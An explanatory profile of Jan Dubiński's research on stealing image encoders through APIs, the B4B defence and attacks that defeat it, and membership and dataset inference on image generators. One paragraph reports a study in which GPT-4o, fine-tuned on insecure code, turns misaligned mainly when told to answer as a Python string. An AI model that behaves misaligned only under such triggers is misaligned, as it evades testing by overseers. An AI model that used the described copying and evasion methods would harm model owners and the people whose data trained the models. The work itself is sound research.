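# Jan Dubiński's research on model theft and training-data privacy, and what it implies for deployed AI

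## Who Jan Dubiński is and what the research asks

Jan Dubiński is a machine-learning researcher in Warsaw who studies what users can extract from an AI model. Companies often keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it over the internet. Customers can still use the model's answers to train a working copy. The answers can also reveal what the developer trained on, which matters to a patient whose scan was used or an illustrator whose drawings were. Dubiński's papers, written with colleagues in Poland and Germany, include attacks that exploit these leaks, a defence against copying, and methods for finding out whether a developer has used somebody's collection of images.

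Dubiński's *CV* lists first degrees in power engineering and in quantitative methods in economics, followed by a master's in computer science from Warsaw University of Technology in 2021. Dubiński began a doctorate there that October. From October 2023 to May 2025, Dubiński also researched systems security and data privacy at IDEAS NCBR, a Polish AI research centre, then joined the Department of Security and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence at NASK, a Polish national research institute. From March to May 2024, Dubiński visited the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany to work on identifying copyrighted data in image generators. Since 2019, Dubiński has also collaborated with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, on neural networks that quickly simulate the readings of a detector at the Large Hadron Collider.

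Reviewers assessed Dubiński's doctoral thesis, *Reliable and Safe Generative Models*, in March and April 2026, though NASK's undated profile, *Jan Dubiński*, lists the doctorate as still in progress. The thesis argues that a useful generative model becomes an asset, so both the model and its training data need protection. Protecting the model from theft helps the company that paid to train it. Protecting the data may also help that company if it owns the data, but it may equally help a photographer who suspects the same company of using their pictures without permission.

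By spring 2026 Dubiński had also moved into a neighbouring field, the study of misaligned language models. Dubiński's *About me* page lists a collaboration with Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, through the Astra Fellowship, which the group's director, Owain Evans, describes as six months of funded work in its offices. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied language models that misbehave broadly after training on something narrow, such as code with deliberate security holes. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of such code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they instructed the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. The experiment is small and artificial, as they acknowledge, and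 does not concern theft or copyright. It shares with the earlier work the premise that training data affect a model's behaviour in ways that an ordinary test can miss.

### A company that sells an image model

Suppose a company collects millions of pictures from the web, trains image models on them and sells access. Customers' programs send requests to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface) and get answers back. The customers never see the models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how a model behaves.

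One of the company's products is an encoder. A customer sends a photograph and receives a representation, which is a long list of numbers. The encoder gives similar pictures similar lists, and all the possible lists form the embedding space. A shop can use these representations to find products that look like a shopper's snapshot, without training a large model of its own. The company also sells a generator, which makes new pictures. The generator may be a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step, or an image autoregressive model (IAR), which predicts an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text.

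A rival could copy the encoder by sending it many pictures, storing the lists it returns, and training another encoder to return nearly the same lists for the same pictures. This is called model stealing, and it requires neither the weights nor the training data. The rival pays for queries instead of the collecting, labour and computing that went into the original. An active defence hinders the copying while it is happening. One example is B4B, an encoder defence that Dubiński and colleagues published in 2023. A reactive defence only identifies a stolen copy afterwards. Dubiński has also worked on attacks, co-authoring a 2024 paper on stealing graph neural networks, which are models that process data about linked items.

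An illustrator might also want to know whether this company trained its model on one particular drawing. A membership inference attack (MIA) is a test for that. A drawing is called a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it wasn't. Training reduces a model's errors on the training data, so its errors on members tend to be a little smaller than its errors on non-members. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026), on which Dubiński is one of three equal lead authors, describes how testers measure this. With a diffusion model, they typically add noise to the image, have the model predict the noise, and measure the error in its prediction. With an IAR, they borrow methods from language models and look at the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of the image. The tester turns the measurement into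 a score and declares the drawing a member if the score passes a threshold.

A lax threshold catches many members but also raises many false alarms. Researchers therefore often fix the false alarms at 1% of non-members and report the share of members the test finds, called the "TPR at 1% FPR" (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate). With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, this threshold wrongly flags ten non-members, so a test that finds only ten members does no better than guessing. Łapacz and colleagues write that most existing tests on large models perform only marginally above chance on fair benchmarks.

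Dataset inference gets round this weakness by asking about a whole collection. The illustrator submits a portfolio as the suspect set, together with a held-out set: drawings of the same kind that certainly played no part in the training. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) sets out the procedure for image generators in three steps. The tester extracts several membership signals for each item, converts them into one score per item, and compares the scores of the two sets with a statistical test, Welch's t-test. This divides the difference between the average scores by the uncertainty of that difference:

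t = (average suspect score − average held-out score) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the scores in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. As the sets grow, the denominator shrinks, so a difference too small to detect in one drawing can become clear across a thousand. If members score higher by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, then with 100 drawings in each set t is about 0.7, which chance easily produces. With 2,000 in each, t is about 3.2, well above the threshold of roughly 2.3 for a 1% risk of a false alarm.

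This assumes that the sets differ only in whether the company trained on them. If the portfolio is in watercolour and the held-out drawings are in ink, the test may detect the difference in medium rather than whether the company trained on the portfolio. A low t does not show that the company didn't train on the portfolio. Koltermann (2025) calls such a result inconclusive in *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used...*, a CISPA press release about CDI, a form of dataset inference for diffusion models that Dubiński and colleagues published in 2025.

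Dataset usage inference estimates what fraction of the portfolio the company took, which even a clear positive result doesn't show. Łapacz and colleagues motivate it with American copyright law, which requires courts judging fair use to consider the "amount and substantiality of the portion used".

How far the illustrator can get with these tests depends on access to the model. An ordinary customer has black-box access and sees only outputs, here the finished pictures or the representations. Grey-box access means seeing some of the model's components, such as the probabilities from which an IAR picks each piece. White-box access covers the weights and the code. The company's engineers have white-box access, a court might order it for an expert, and everybody has it if the company publishes the model. A finished picture mostly does not show prediction errors and probabilities, so the people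 with the strongest reason to run a test are often the least able to. Antoni Kowalczuk, one of the researchers behind CDI, told Koltermann that some of CDI's measurements need full access to the model and its code.

### One test, two uses

Membership inference is called an attack because it can expose private information. Suppose the company had trained on scans from a cancer clinic. Someone who has a person's scan and can show that it was in the training data learns that the person was a patient there, which the clinic had a duty to keep private. The illustrator would use the same measurements and arithmetic to look for evidence of unlicensed use of drawings, but that test could reveal something the company would prefer to hide, not a patient's secret.

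The snooper and the illustrator need different levels of certainty. A snooper can profit from a test that is right about a few people and useless for everyone else. An illustrator who goes to court must keep the risk of a false accusation low and persuade a judge that the held-out drawings made for a fair comparison. Dataset inference suits the illustrator's purpose better. It also exposes less because, as Kowalczuk pointed out to Koltermann, it can succeed without identifying which images the company used. But it is still a privacy attack. If the collection is one person's photo album, for example, the result reveals something about that person.

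The illustrator and the snooper rely on the same method, so changes that strengthen or weaken it affect both. When somebody invents a sharper membership attack, auditors can build it into their tests. When a developer makes a model leak less, perhaps to protect the patients in its training data, the illustrator's evidence weakens along with the snooper's. Łapacz and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit's estimates become less stable when the model leaks little about membership. A company with something to hide would therefore have a respectable reason to adopt strong privacy protection. The technique itself can't serve the illustrator while excluding the snooper, but rules about access might, if they gave a court's expert white-box access and everybody else only the finished pictures.

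### SprintML and "Protecting Creativity"

Much of Dubiński's work on theft and training data comes from a collaboration with SprintML (Secure, Private, Robust, Interpretable and Trustworthy Machine Learning), a research group at CISPA. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic lead the group together and, according to CISPA, founded it. Dziedzic says his research aims for secure and trustworthy "Machine Learning as a Service", the business of the company in the example above, with methods that preserve "data privacy and model confidentiality". Dubiński's thesis addresses nearly the same two concerns. Boenisch puts more weight on the individual. In an interview with CISPA, she objected that many privacy methods set one level of protection for a whole group, such as all the patients in a hospital, although people differ in how much protection they need.

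Both leaders came to CISPA from the Vector Institute in Toronto, where they were postdoctoral fellows under Nicolas Papernot, according to CISPA's pages on Dziedzic and Boenisch. Papernot and two co-authors introduced dataset inference in a 2021 paper subtitled *Ownership Resolution in Machine Learning*. They intended it as a reactive defence for model owners. A company could show that a rival's model was a stolen copy because the copy carried traces of the company's own training data. Illustrators might now use the same tool against AI companies. Dziedzic was also publishing on the theft of encoders by 2022, a year before B4B.

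Dubiński works in Warsaw and has been a visitor at CISPA and a regular co-author of researchers there. His CV lists only one stay at CISPA, the three months in 2024, but he had already worked with Boenisch and Dziedzic on B4B. The three also co-wrote CDI and the paper on privacy attacks on IARs, both from 2025, and the 2026 paper on dataset usage inference. The 2023 study of membership inference on large diffusion models, which produced the LAION-mi benchmark, had no CISPA author, though Kowalczuk, who also worked on it, later became a PhD student there. Koltermann attributes CDI to Kowalczuk and does not mention Dubiński, but the CV lists Dubiński first, with an asterisk beside both names, which usually marks equal contribution.

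Public funding also ties the groups together. The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the project *Protecting Creativity* since 2024, with Dziedzic as applicant and Boenisch as co-investigator. Tomasz Trzciński, a co-author of B4B and the 2023 membership study, leads the Polish half, which Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) funds. The researchers want to find out how generative models memorise training data, which can then resurface in their outputs. They also plan methods for artists to check whether a developer improperly used their work, and for model owners to confirm or refute that their model produced a particular piece of harmful content. The rest of the project covers active defences against model theft and ways to prove ownership in court when those defences fail.

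In their summary for NCN, the applicants argue that a model should be treated as the intellectual property of whoever trained it, given the investment in data, computing and labour. This conflicts slightly with the help they promise to artists. An illustrator whose drawings a company used for training without payment may well dispute that the model belongs to the company alone, and a method that proves the drawings were in the training data would strengthen the objection.

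Dubiński also leads a separate NCN project on whether, and to what extent, a developer used a given dataset. The project summary opens with a digital artist who finds an image generator producing pictures eerily like the artist's own. According to the summary, creators, publishers and institutions have no reliable tools for checking whether their work was used. The project's hypothesis is that training data leave faint statistical traces even where the model has not memorised them word for word or pixel for pixel, and that combining enough traces makes the use detectable. Dubiński plans to estimate the fraction of a dataset that a developer used, make the tests work on collections as small as one artist's portfolio, remove the need for data known not to have been used in training (non-members), and extend the methods to models that handle both text and images. Łapacz and colleagues acknowledge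 both this grant and "Protecting Creativity". Their method, NU-DUI, estimates the fraction used and replaces the missing non-members with synthetic images.

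## How an API can make its encoder harder to copy

A rival who copies a model through its API learns more from a long answer than from a short one. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories returns ten probabilities or just the most likely category. An encoder returns its whole representation of the picture, which for SimSiam, the main test case in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* by Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), is 2,048 numbers. The rival can check the copy against all of them.

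The rival can also reuse each answer for slightly altered versions of the same photograph, because an encoder gives them nearly the same representation. Sha, He and colleagues (2023), in *Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!*, improved on plain imitation by also training the copy to keep the representations of different pictures apart. In one test, a classifier built on their copy was 71.4% accurate, compared with 45.7% for one built on a copy made by plain imitation. They also found that encoders were more vulnerable to conventional stealing attacks than the classifiers that customers build on top of them.

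Shorter outputs are not always safer, though. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, copied models that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. They compared copies trained on full representations, on category probabilities, and on a two-dimensional projection of the kind used to plot data. On the Citeseer dataset, the original model was 83.4% accurate. Copies trained on representations reached 81.0% to 82.8%, depending on the copy's design. Copies trained on probabilities did just as well, at 81.4% to 82.7%, and those trained on the projection still reached 63.1% to 76.6%. With representations or probabilities, the attack matched the best earlier method using half as many queries.

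These accuracies somewhat overstate how well the attack copies the model. The original model learned from 20% of the items in each dataset, while the attacker queried it about a further 30% and had the correct labels for those items when training the final classifier. On the Coauthor Physics dataset, copies trained on representations were more accurate than the original, at about 94% against 91%, so some of that success must come from the attacker's own labels. Fidelity is a better measure of copying. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, define it as the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. On Citeseer, fidelity was 82% to 85% for copies trained on representations. A rival who wants a product to sell cares mostly about accuracy, but someone who wants to study the copy to find inputs that fool the original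 needs fidelity.

### Why identifying a stolen copy may be too late

In 2022 Dziedzic and colleagues published a watermark for encoders, a hidden pattern that a copy inherits and the owner can check for. The same year they adapted dataset inference to identify stolen encoders. In the B4B paper, Dubiński and colleagues argue that such reactive defences come too late, because the rival already has the model. Oliynyk and colleagues also argue that, because current law protects models as trade secrets, an owner cannot defend its ownership by legal means once the secret is out.

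A rival can also try to remove the watermark from a copied encoder. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes how rotating, scaling or shifting the whole embedding space can do this. Every number changes, but similar pictures still get similar representations, so the copy remains useful. The thesis *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) presents a sturdier watermark for text encoders, which survives an attack based on paraphrasing. The thesis reports near-perfect verification from a single sample.

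Active defences before B4B altered the representations sent to every customer, either by adding noise or by truncating them. Dubiński and colleagues tested constant noise on SimSiam, measuring the accuracy of classifiers that sort CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Weak noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, left honest customers' accuracy at 90.2% and barely affected a copy made with 50,000 queries, which scored 64.9%. Strong noise, with a standard deviation of 10, reduced the copy's accuracy to 36.3% but also reduced honest customers' accuracy to 65.1%. B4B aims to apply the strong noise only to thieves.

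### How B4B works

B4B distinguishes honest customers from thieves by tracking how much of the embedding space each account's queries have covered. An honest customer usually has one task, such as recognising house numbers, and sends similar pictures. A thief wants to reproduce the whole encoder, and Dziedzic's earlier work had found that querying with a varied collection such as ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand categories, produces a better copy than querying with a narrow one.

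The defence uses locality-sensitive hashing to estimate how much of the embedding space an account has covered. The hashing sorts representations into buckets so that close neighbours probably share a bucket and distant ones probably don't. Dubiński and colleagues use random projections. In the usual version of that technique, a program draws twelve random cuts through the embedding space and records which side of each cut a representation falls on, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible buckets. An account's coverage is the fraction of buckets that contain at least one of the representations it has received.

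The number of buckets matters. With 256 buckets, ImageNet images filled nearly all of them after about 50,000 queries. With 16,384, even ImageNet never filled more than 40%. With 4,096, honest users' tasks filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet filled 80% after about 100,000.

The second part of B4B turns coverage into a cost. The API adds random Gaussian noise to the representations, with a standard deviation σ that depends on the coverage c:

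σ = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × c/β) − 1)

The provider chooses how much noise to add, α, and the coverage at which to add that much, β. A very small λ keeps the noise low until coverage is high. In the main experiments, λ is 10⁻⁶, α is 1 and β is 0.8, so the noise σ is about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. It grows roughly tenfold with every 13 percentage points of coverage.

Dubiński and colleagues found that honest customers' accuracy falls to chance at around σ = 0.5, which this formula reaches at 76% coverage. This is hard to reconcile with their test of constant noise, in which honest customers still scored 65% on CIFAR10 at σ = 10. The exact noise level that makes the service useless is therefore uncertain.

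A thief could open several accounts, known as sybils, and keep the coverage of each one low. To counter this, B4B's third part transforms the representations differently for each account. It may shuffle the numbers in a representation, insert constants, convert the list to zeros and ones, or apply an affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch and shift the whole embedding space. An honest customer trains a classifier on the transformed representations, so they never need the originals. A thief with two accounts receives two incompatible sets of representations and has to use queries to learn how to convert one into the other.

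Most of these transformations barely reduce accuracy for honest customers. The exception is the conversion to zeros and ones, which was also the hardest to translate back. It cut accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 75.5% to 68.4% with SimSiam and from 70.7% to 59.5% with DINO, the second encoder in the study. The main experiments used affine transformations instead.

### What B4B did to the copies

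Dubiński and colleagues presented B4B at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. They judged each stolen copy by training a simple classifier on its representations and measuring the accuracy on several tasks. They also tried stealing the encoder with images from LAION-5B, a huge collection crawled from the web, to see whether B4B worked when the attacker's images were unlike the encoder's training data. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent without a defence, then with B4B.

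| Who queries SimSiam | CIFAR10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.4 → 90.2 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 91.2 → 91.7 |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet pictures | 65.2 → 35.7 | 63.1 → 19.7 | 88.5 → 70.0 |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet pictures | 68.1 → 12.0 | 61.5 → 20.0 | 89.0 → 69.6 |
| Thief, 100,000 LAION pictures | 64.9 → 41.0 | 59.0 → 34.4 | 84.5 → 72.9 |

The defence barely affects honest customers. In the most striking result, the accuracy of a thief's copy on CIFAR10 fell from 68.1% to 12.0%, where guessing would score 10%. But that thief kept buying answers after the noise had ruined them. A thief who stopped at 50,000 answers got 35.7%, and one who used LAION got 41.0%. A provider should judge the defence by the best copy anyone made, so the fairer summary is a fall from 68% to about 41%. That is still a large loss for the thief, especially as even the undefended copy was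 more than 20 points worse than the original.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, classifiers that use the copied encoders still reach about 70% accuracy. Even so, the defence has made the copies worse than no encoder at all, because the dataset is so easy that a linear classifier can score above 80% on the raw pixels.

Opening a second account helped the thief somewhat. With 50,000 queries from each account, and the first 10,000 of each used to learn the translation, the copy reached 39.6% on CIFAR10. Dubiński and colleagues then divided a total of 100,000 queries among more accounts. The copy reached 33.9% with three accounts and 26.6% with six, and they calculate that with ten accounts the translation would use up all the data. This depends on the fixed total, because a thief who could make more queries would have some left over.

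The results with DINO were similar. The defense lowered honest users' accuracy on CIFAR10 from 94.5% to 94.3%, and lowered the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 queries from 75.1% to 19.3%. A copy made through two accounts reached 45.6%.

### Honest customers with varied data

Honest customers were easy to distinguish from thieves in these experiments, because each of the four datasets that represented them has only ten categories. A shoe shop might query just as narrowly, but a marketplace that sells everything would not, nor would a photo library making millions of pictures searchable. B4B would treat the marketplace's and photo library's queries much like a thief's, since it measures only coverage, regardless of why a customer wants the representations.

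Such a customer would notice little at first. Until coverage reaches two-thirds, the noise stays below 0.1, a level that lowered honest customers' scores by less than a percentage point in the test of constant noise. By the time coverage has risen another ten percentage points, the noise has reached 0.5. Because B4B counts everything an account has ever received, a growing marketplace's search engine could work well at first and then suddenly get much worse.

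Dubiński and colleagues allowed for this to some extent. They set β at 80%, far above the coverage of their honest tasks, to leave room for more complex ones. They also measured coverage for ImageNet pictures of 118 dog breeds, and it fell between the coverage for CIFAR10 and for the full ImageNet. This is reassuring for a customer with a difficult task, but dogs are a single subject, and the paper has no accuracy results for an honest customer whose pictures are as varied as a thief's.

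In a real API, the provider would have to choose the threshold without knowing what its future customers will send. A stricter threshold can make the copy much worse. With β at 50%, the accuracy of the copy made with 50,000 queries fell to 15.5% on CIFAR10. With β at 30%, however, the same copy recovered to 30.8%, while honest customers' accuracy dropped to 88.1%. Lowering α to 0.1 at that threshold brought honest customers back to 90.2% and cut the copy to 20.0%, even though the target noise was weaker. Results this erratic make it hard for a provider to choose settings. The settings also don't carry over between encoders. DINO's representations are about a thousand times larger than SimSiam's, so α had to be 1,000 instead of 1. Dubiński and colleagues concede that the tuning is hard to automate, and suggest training a model to set the penalty, which would require a relatively large number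 of examples.

B4B's design also lets a provider charge users more as their coverage grows, or require computation, waiting time or disk space from them, without degrading the answers. A marketplace would probably accept a higher bill more readily than a broken search engine. The experiments tested only noise, so they don't show how well a rising price would deter thieves.

### Attackers who know about B4B

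B4B does not protect against a thief who wants only part of the encoder's functionality. A rival who only needs to recognise shoes can query the API with images of shoes, stay well below the threshold and receive almost perfect representations. This rival behaves exactly like a legitimate customer. Dubiński and colleagues exclude this case by defining the adversary as somebody who wants the encoder's overall functionality.

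A more ambitious thief could copy one region of the embedding space at a time, using a separate account for each. The noise would then do little, and the defence would depend on the transformations. Dubiński and colleagues anticipated this and considered several ways of dividing the work between accounts. They argue that each time the thief must at least translate between two accounts' embeddings, or else let one account cover so much of the space that its outputs become noisy again. Their experiments with two to six accounts partly support this. They don't report an experiment in which each account kept to one kind of picture, which would test the objection more directly.

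The transformations also have to preserve whatever honest customers need, which is mostly what a thief needs too. A rotated or shifted embedding space, for example, is still a good embedding space, as the work on fingerprinting also points out. The transformations can make the encoder harder to copy, but the API's answers still contain the information a thief needs.

In the most direct test of B4B, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed an attack against it. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* reports that the attack got past all three parts of B4B and produced a copy that performed almost as well as the original encoder. If this result holds up, B4B stops thieves who query naively but not those who have studied the defense. The result should count for more than the original paper's argument about informed attackers, because Xiao and colleagues built and ran such an attack.

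Other defences have similar trouble. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied methods that alter an encoder's answers, for example by rounding the numbers. They trained one program to recognise, with over 99% accuracy, which defence an API was using, and another to restore the original answers. This improved the accuracy of existing stealing attacks by up to 24.63%. They also say that B4B faces the same problem as the marketplace, because an "anomalous query" is still difficult to define in practice.

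These percentages should not be compared with B4B's to rank the defences. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models and closely examined the 47 on image classifiers. Only a minority of the 47 stated explicitly what the attacker was assumed to know and be able to do, and some of those ran experiments that didn't match. Attackers differed in the data they had, the outputs they received and the number of queries they could make, so only a small fraction of the attacks could be fairly compared. There is even less research on encoders, and Oliynyk and colleagues consider work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. Podhajski and colleagues found a more basic fault in the code of the attack they were trying to beat. Its test data overlapped with the data used for training and querying, so they reran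 the attack on separate data before comparing it with their own.

B4B's evaluation is better than many by these standards. It specifies what the attacker can do, varies the number of queries and tests data from a different source. But its main results give only the copies' accuracy on a few tasks. They don't show how often a classifier built on the copy would agree with one built on the original, which a provider would also want to know if it were worried about attackers using a copy to find the original's weaknesses.

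It is hard to find out whether companies use such defences. Ren and colleagues write that many encoder providers have adopted methods that alter the answers, but they name none, and none of the studies discussed here identifies a company that uses B4B. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, a dissertation from an industrial doctoral programme at Bosch, showed that attackers can copy control systems and medical models even with very little knowledge of them, and urged companies to deploy protection. For language models, Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, described the defences against copying through APIs as "fragmented and unevaluated". Providers may still have defences they don't disclose, and a company using B4B would have good reason not to advertise it now that Xiao and colleagues have published an attack on it.

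## Can one image be shown to have been in the training data?

An illustrator who suspects a company doesn't want to copy its model, only to know whether it trained on a particular drawing. With a diffusion model, the simplest test is to add noise to the drawing and measure how well the model predicts that noise:

x_t = √a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × ε

loss = ‖ε − f(x_t, t)‖²

Here x is the drawing, ε is the noise, and a_t sets how much of the drawing remains at step t. The model's estimate of the noise is f(x_t, t), and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. Members tend to have a lower loss, so the loss-threshold attack classifies the drawing as a member if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

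Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, tried this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator with 890 million parameters. They measured the loss at step 100, which earlier researchers had found the most revealing, and averaged it over five random draws of noise. Testing whether the attack works was harder, because it requires pictures known to be in the training data and comparable pictures known not to be. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on more than two billion web pictures with English captions from the LAION-5B collection, which has no separate test set.

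Other researchers had worked around this in two ways, and Dubiński and colleagues argue that both are misleading. Some fine-tuned the model on part of a small new collection and used the rest as non-members. The model then trains on the same few pictures so often that it overfits, learning the individual pictures in detail, and almost any attack appears to work. Others left the model unchanged but took their non-members from a different dataset, so an attack can succeed just by recognising which dataset a picture came from.

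### How LAION-mi avoids both errors

Dubiński and colleagues built a benchmark, LAION-mi, that leaves Stable Diffusion unmodified. Its members come from LAION Aesthetics v2 5+, a set of about 600 million of the better-looking training pictures. Its non-members come from a part of LAION-5B that the developers had not used because the captions were not in English. LAION had already machine-translated those captions, and the benchmark includes only non-members that met the same aesthetic cutoff.

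The same picture often appears on the web with captions in several languages, so some of these non-members could have been in the training data. For each of 160,000 candidates, Dubiński and colleagues searched LAION-5B for up to 40 similar pictures and kept the matches with English captions. They discarded a candidate if its representation was too close to that of its nearest match. This strict cut-off removed about 75% of the candidates, leaving 42,500. They then checked 300 of these by eye and found no duplicates, which suggests that fewer than 1% of the remaining pictures were duplicates.

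The captions were still a problem because machine translations don't read like ordinary English captions. A simple classifier could tell members' captions from non-members' with 90% accuracy without using Stable Diffusion. Dubiński and colleagues used this classifier as a filter. They drew new members from the large pool and kept only those it misclassified as non-members. They then trained a second classifier on the result, kept only members that both classifiers misclassified, and repeated the process once more. After three rounds they had 40,000 members from about 5 million candidates, and a new classifier did little better than chance.

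The match is close but not perfect. On a standard measure, the distance between the captions of members and non-members fell from 66.4 to 13.5, compared with about 9.8 between two random halves of the same set. The filter also makes the members unusual, because it kept only the roughly one in 125 candidates whose captions most resembled translations.

### What the attacks found

For comparison, Dubiński and colleagues deliberately repeated the fine-tuning error by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 633 captioned pictures of Pokémon and holding back 200 as non-members. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for some of their attacks, where guessing would score 1%.

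| Attack | Access | Fine-tuned on Pokémon | Unmodified, LAION-mi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | White-box | 80.9 | 1.92 |
| Partial denoising, error in the compressed image | White-box | 99.5 | 2.42 |
| Reversed noising, loss | White-box | 97.3 | 2.51 |
| Generate from the caption, compare compressed images | Grey-box | 7.15 | 0.93 |
| Generate from the caption, compare pixels | Black-box | 12.0 | 0.35 |

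Reversed noising gives the model a picture with the wrong amount of noise for the current step, which the model should handle better if it was trained on that picture. It was the best threshold attack on LAION-mi. In a test of 500 members and 500 non-members, it would correctly flag about 13 of the 500 members and wrongly flag 5 non-members. About 72% of the flagged pictures would be members, but only because half of the pictures tested were members. With 100 members and 900 non-members, it would flag two or three members and nine non-members, so most of the flagged pictures would not be members.

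The black-box attack, the only one in the table that an ordinary customer could run, did worse than guessing. Given the same 1,000 pictures, it would flag about two members and five non-members.

More elaborate attacks barely helped. A classifier that combined errors from many steps reached 2.75%. The strongest known attack needs dozens of shadow models, but training even one Stable Diffusion from scratch would cost about $600,000. A cheaper substitute, which fine-tuned the model for a single step on each picture, scored 2.21%. Results also varied with the choice of test pictures. Some splits scored almost ten times higher than others, so Dubiński and colleagues averaged each threshold attack over 100 random subsets.

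Dubiński and colleagues admit that some images they counted as members may not have been in the training data. LAION distributes links rather than pictures, and somebody may have changed or deleted a picture before Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded it. About 10% of the links were dead when the researchers tried them. Wrongly counted members would make the attacks look weaker than they are, but probably not by much. If a tenth of the members were wrongly counted and the attack treated them like any other non-members, the true rate would be about 2.7% instead of 2.51%.

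### Later attacks on diffusion models

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, reached the same conclusion with three other attacks, all based on the loss. Against Stable Diffusion v1.5, at a 1% false positive rate, the attacks found 21% to 31% of members when the non-members came from COCO, a separate collection of everyday photographs, but only 1.3% to 1.6% when the non-members came from LAION's translated pictures. They also found close to 1% of members on two other generators.

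They also trained an image classifier that never consulted the generator. On new pictures, it identified 90% of the LAION members while wrongly flagging 12% of the COCO non-members, so earlier attacks could have succeeded on that comparison without detecting membership. With the translated pictures it flagged 46% of members and 39% of non-members. This is useful outside support for the way LAION-mi chooses its non-members. (Liang and You write that Dubiński and colleagues ran no attacks on their dataset, which is wrong.)

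Attacks that train a classifier on signals from inside the model did better. These signals include gradients, which show how training on a picture would change the weights. On new pictures, the better of two versions flagged 70% of members and 27% of non-members. Liang and You count this as a failure, and one such flag is too weak to justify accusing a company. But this version did much better than the classifier that had no access to the model, so the model's internals probably hold some information about membership that the loss doesn't reveal. CDI builds on this possibility by combining weak signals from many pictures.

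Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) make the most prominent claim of success with black-box access in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. Their attack, ReDiffuse, needs only an API that returns variations of a customer's picture by adding noise and then removing it. The attacker requests ten variations, averages them and compares the average with the original. If the picture was in the training data, the model's errors should point in random directions and largely cancel out. If it wasn't, the errors may point in a similar direction, and averaging won't remove them. Li and colleagues prove that the average approaches a training picture as the number of variations grows, provided the errors average to zero, which they concede is a strong assumption.

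ReDiffuse identified 20.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate on unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, or 21.7% with machine-written captions. This test avoids the fine-tuning error but has the other one, because its members came from LAION and its non-members from COCO. Li and colleagues also tested ReDiffuse on DALL-E 2, a commercial generator from OpenAI, using 30 famous paintings as presumed members and pictures made by another AI model as non-members. They acknowledge that the two groups may be different kinds of image and that OpenAI may not have trained on every painting.

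In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested ReDiffuse more fairly, on LAION-mi. It had an AUC of 51% on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where guessing gives 50%. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Li and colleagues' reported success on Stable Diffusion therefore seems to come mostly from the difference between the datasets.

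Qi and colleagues had more success by changing the caption instead of the picture. A language model writes several versions of the caption, altering the wording, style or some of the content. The generator produces ten pictures from each version, and the attacker measures how closely the best of them resemble the suspect picture. The idea is that training ties a picture to a range of similar captions, so the generator keeps producing close matches to a training picture when its caption changes a little. On the same model and benchmark, this attack had an AUC of 66% and found 15.8% of members at a 5% false positive rate, about three times as many as guessing would find.

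This is real progress for a tester with only black-box access, and it shows the 0.35% from 2023 was not the limit. It is still weak evidence about one picture. Given 500 members and 500 non-members, a tester would correctly flag 79 members and wrongly flag 25 non-members. Qi and colleagues also report success on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, using LAION pictures as members and Flickr pictures from 2025 as non-members. They matched the two groups carefully, but the companies haven't published their training data, so the LAION pictures are only presumed to be in it.

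The mismatch error still occurs despite the warnings. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) presents another attack on Stable Diffusion and tests it with LAION members and COCO non-members.

### Why image autoregressive models leak more

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, found a much stronger signal in a newer kind of generator. The pieces that an IAR predicts are called tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each given the earlier ones, gives the probability of the whole picture:

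p(x) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_N | t₁, …, t_{N−1})

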